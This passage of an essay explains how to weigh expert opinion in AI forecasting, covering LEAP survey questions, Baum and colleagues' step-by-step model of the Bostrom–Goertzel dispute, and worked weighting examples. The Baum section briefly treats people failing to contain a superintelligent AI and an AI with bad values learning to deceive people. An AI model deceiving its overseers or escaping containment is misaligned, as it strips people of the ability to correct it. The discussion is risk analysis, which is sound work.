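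The expected share is

P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it isn't.

Three panellists with very different beliefs could therefore all answer 23%, as these invented figures show.

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
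| 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |

Nobody can convert the 23% into a probability without knowing how much each expert trusts the panel. Some respondents may also have misread the question and simply given a probability, so even the corrected result is hard to interpret.

Panellists might also disagree in 2030 about what happened, since people already disagree about whether the slow scenario describes the present. In that scenario, household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The forum post called this scenario far too ambitious for the slowest option. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought it had already happened.

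The AGI question is better because it asks for a real probability, but this is the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than the probability that it does. An expert might think that AGI has an 85% chance of existing before 2100, and that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it existed and wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it didn't. That expert should answer 79.5%, which is close to the survey's median.

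The date is more sensitive to when the panel agrees that AGI has arrived. If panellists took three years to agree, a 20% chance of agreement by 2039 would mean a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If they were easily impressed and agreed too early, the chance of AGI would reach 20% only after 2039. A forecaster who treats LEAP's figures as forecasts of AGI itself assumes that the panel will correctly recognise AGI at roughly the time it arrives.

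### Breaking a disagreement into steps

Giving an expert's opinion a single weight assumes the expert is equally trustworthy on every part of a question. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) avoid this assumption in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They took a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel over how likely superintelligent AI is to cause a catastrophe, broke it into three steps, and decided separately how much to trust each man on each step.

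| Step towards catastrophe | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 51% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 0.3 | 55% |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 0.9 | 90.5% |

Multiplying the combined figures gives about 25%, compared with 51% from Bostrom's figures alone and 10% from Goertzel's. Baum and colleagues estimated these probabilities from their own reading of the two men's arguments. They mostly sided with Goertzel on containment, because they thought an AI with bad values would reveal them before it learned to deceive people. On the last step they mostly sided with Bostrom, because they saw no reason for AIs to converge on one set of values.

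Weighing each step separately can change the answer even when the weights are equal. Giving Bostrom and Goertzel a weight of 0.5 each on every step produces 26%, whereas averaging their final answers gives 31%. The step-by-step method allows for the possibility that Bostrom is right about one step and Goertzel about another.

Baum and colleagues warn that their estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They also assumed that superintelligence is possible and that someone will build it, so their numbers can't be used to judge whether it is feasible. But their method can be applied to the 2039 example. LEAP didn't ask its experts for this breakdown, so the figures are invented to match the two totals.

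| | Forecaster | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice for AGI | 70% | 20% |
| AGI by 2039 if they do | 75% | 60% |
| AGI by 2039 if they don't | 25% | 10% |
| Overall chance of AGI by 2039 | 60% | 20% |

If the forecaster adopted the experts' view of current methods and changed nothing else, the estimate would fall from 60% to 35%. Adopting only the experts' two conditional forecasts about timing would lower it to 45%. The forecaster should therefore spend more time on the argument about current methods.

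The forecaster might also trust the experts more on the technical question than on dates. With a weight of 0.6 on their view of current methods and 0.2 on their two timing forecasts, the overall estimate is 42%.

Adding steps to an estimate helps only if someone knows something about each one. Multiplying a long chain of guesses can make the estimate look better founded than it is, and one number set too low can make the whole estimate too low.

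### Different weights for different questions

Expert opinion deserves most of the weight on whether superhuman AI is possible. If a known law of physics or computation ruled it out, somebody would probably have shown this by now, and other specialists could check the argument. People who disagree bitterly about dates and dangers mostly agree that it is possible, so neither commercial interest nor academic caution explains the agreement well. A weight of about 0.8 seems reasonable for an outsider. The chance that AGI is impossible could be higher or lower than 3.9%, the share of researchers in the Cybernews poll who called it impossible.

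Experts are well informed but badly split on whether current methods can produce superhuman AI, so a forecaster learns little from counting how many take each side. It is better to compare their arguments and give more weight to people who have seen unpublished results or who disagree with their own employer. Giving expert opinion a total weight of around 0.5 makes sense for someone who can follow the technical debate, and more for someone who can't.

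A forecaster should also decide in advance what evidence would change the estimate. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would call for rethinking the assumptions behind later dates: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

For near-term capabilities, recent trends should usually get more weight than expert medians. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. Todd says the record had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. A weight of about 0.2 on the median seems enough, mainly to allow for obstacles that the trend doesn't show. Forecasters who have been accurate since the faster trend began deserve more weight. Todd also warns against extending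 benchmark scores in a straight line, because on the curve he describes, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

On timing, a forecaster with a carefully tested model might give experts a weight of about 0.3, and one with only a hunch might give them about 0.7. In the worked example, those weights give a 47% and a 30% chance of AGI by 2039, respectively, before any correction. The spread of expert opinion matters more than the median when deciding whether to prepare. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't, a case where disagreement is no reason to do nothing.

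When the next LEAP survey comes out, its figures should replace the old ones in the calculation, because many of the same people will be answering and their new forecasts will already reflect most of what they knew before.
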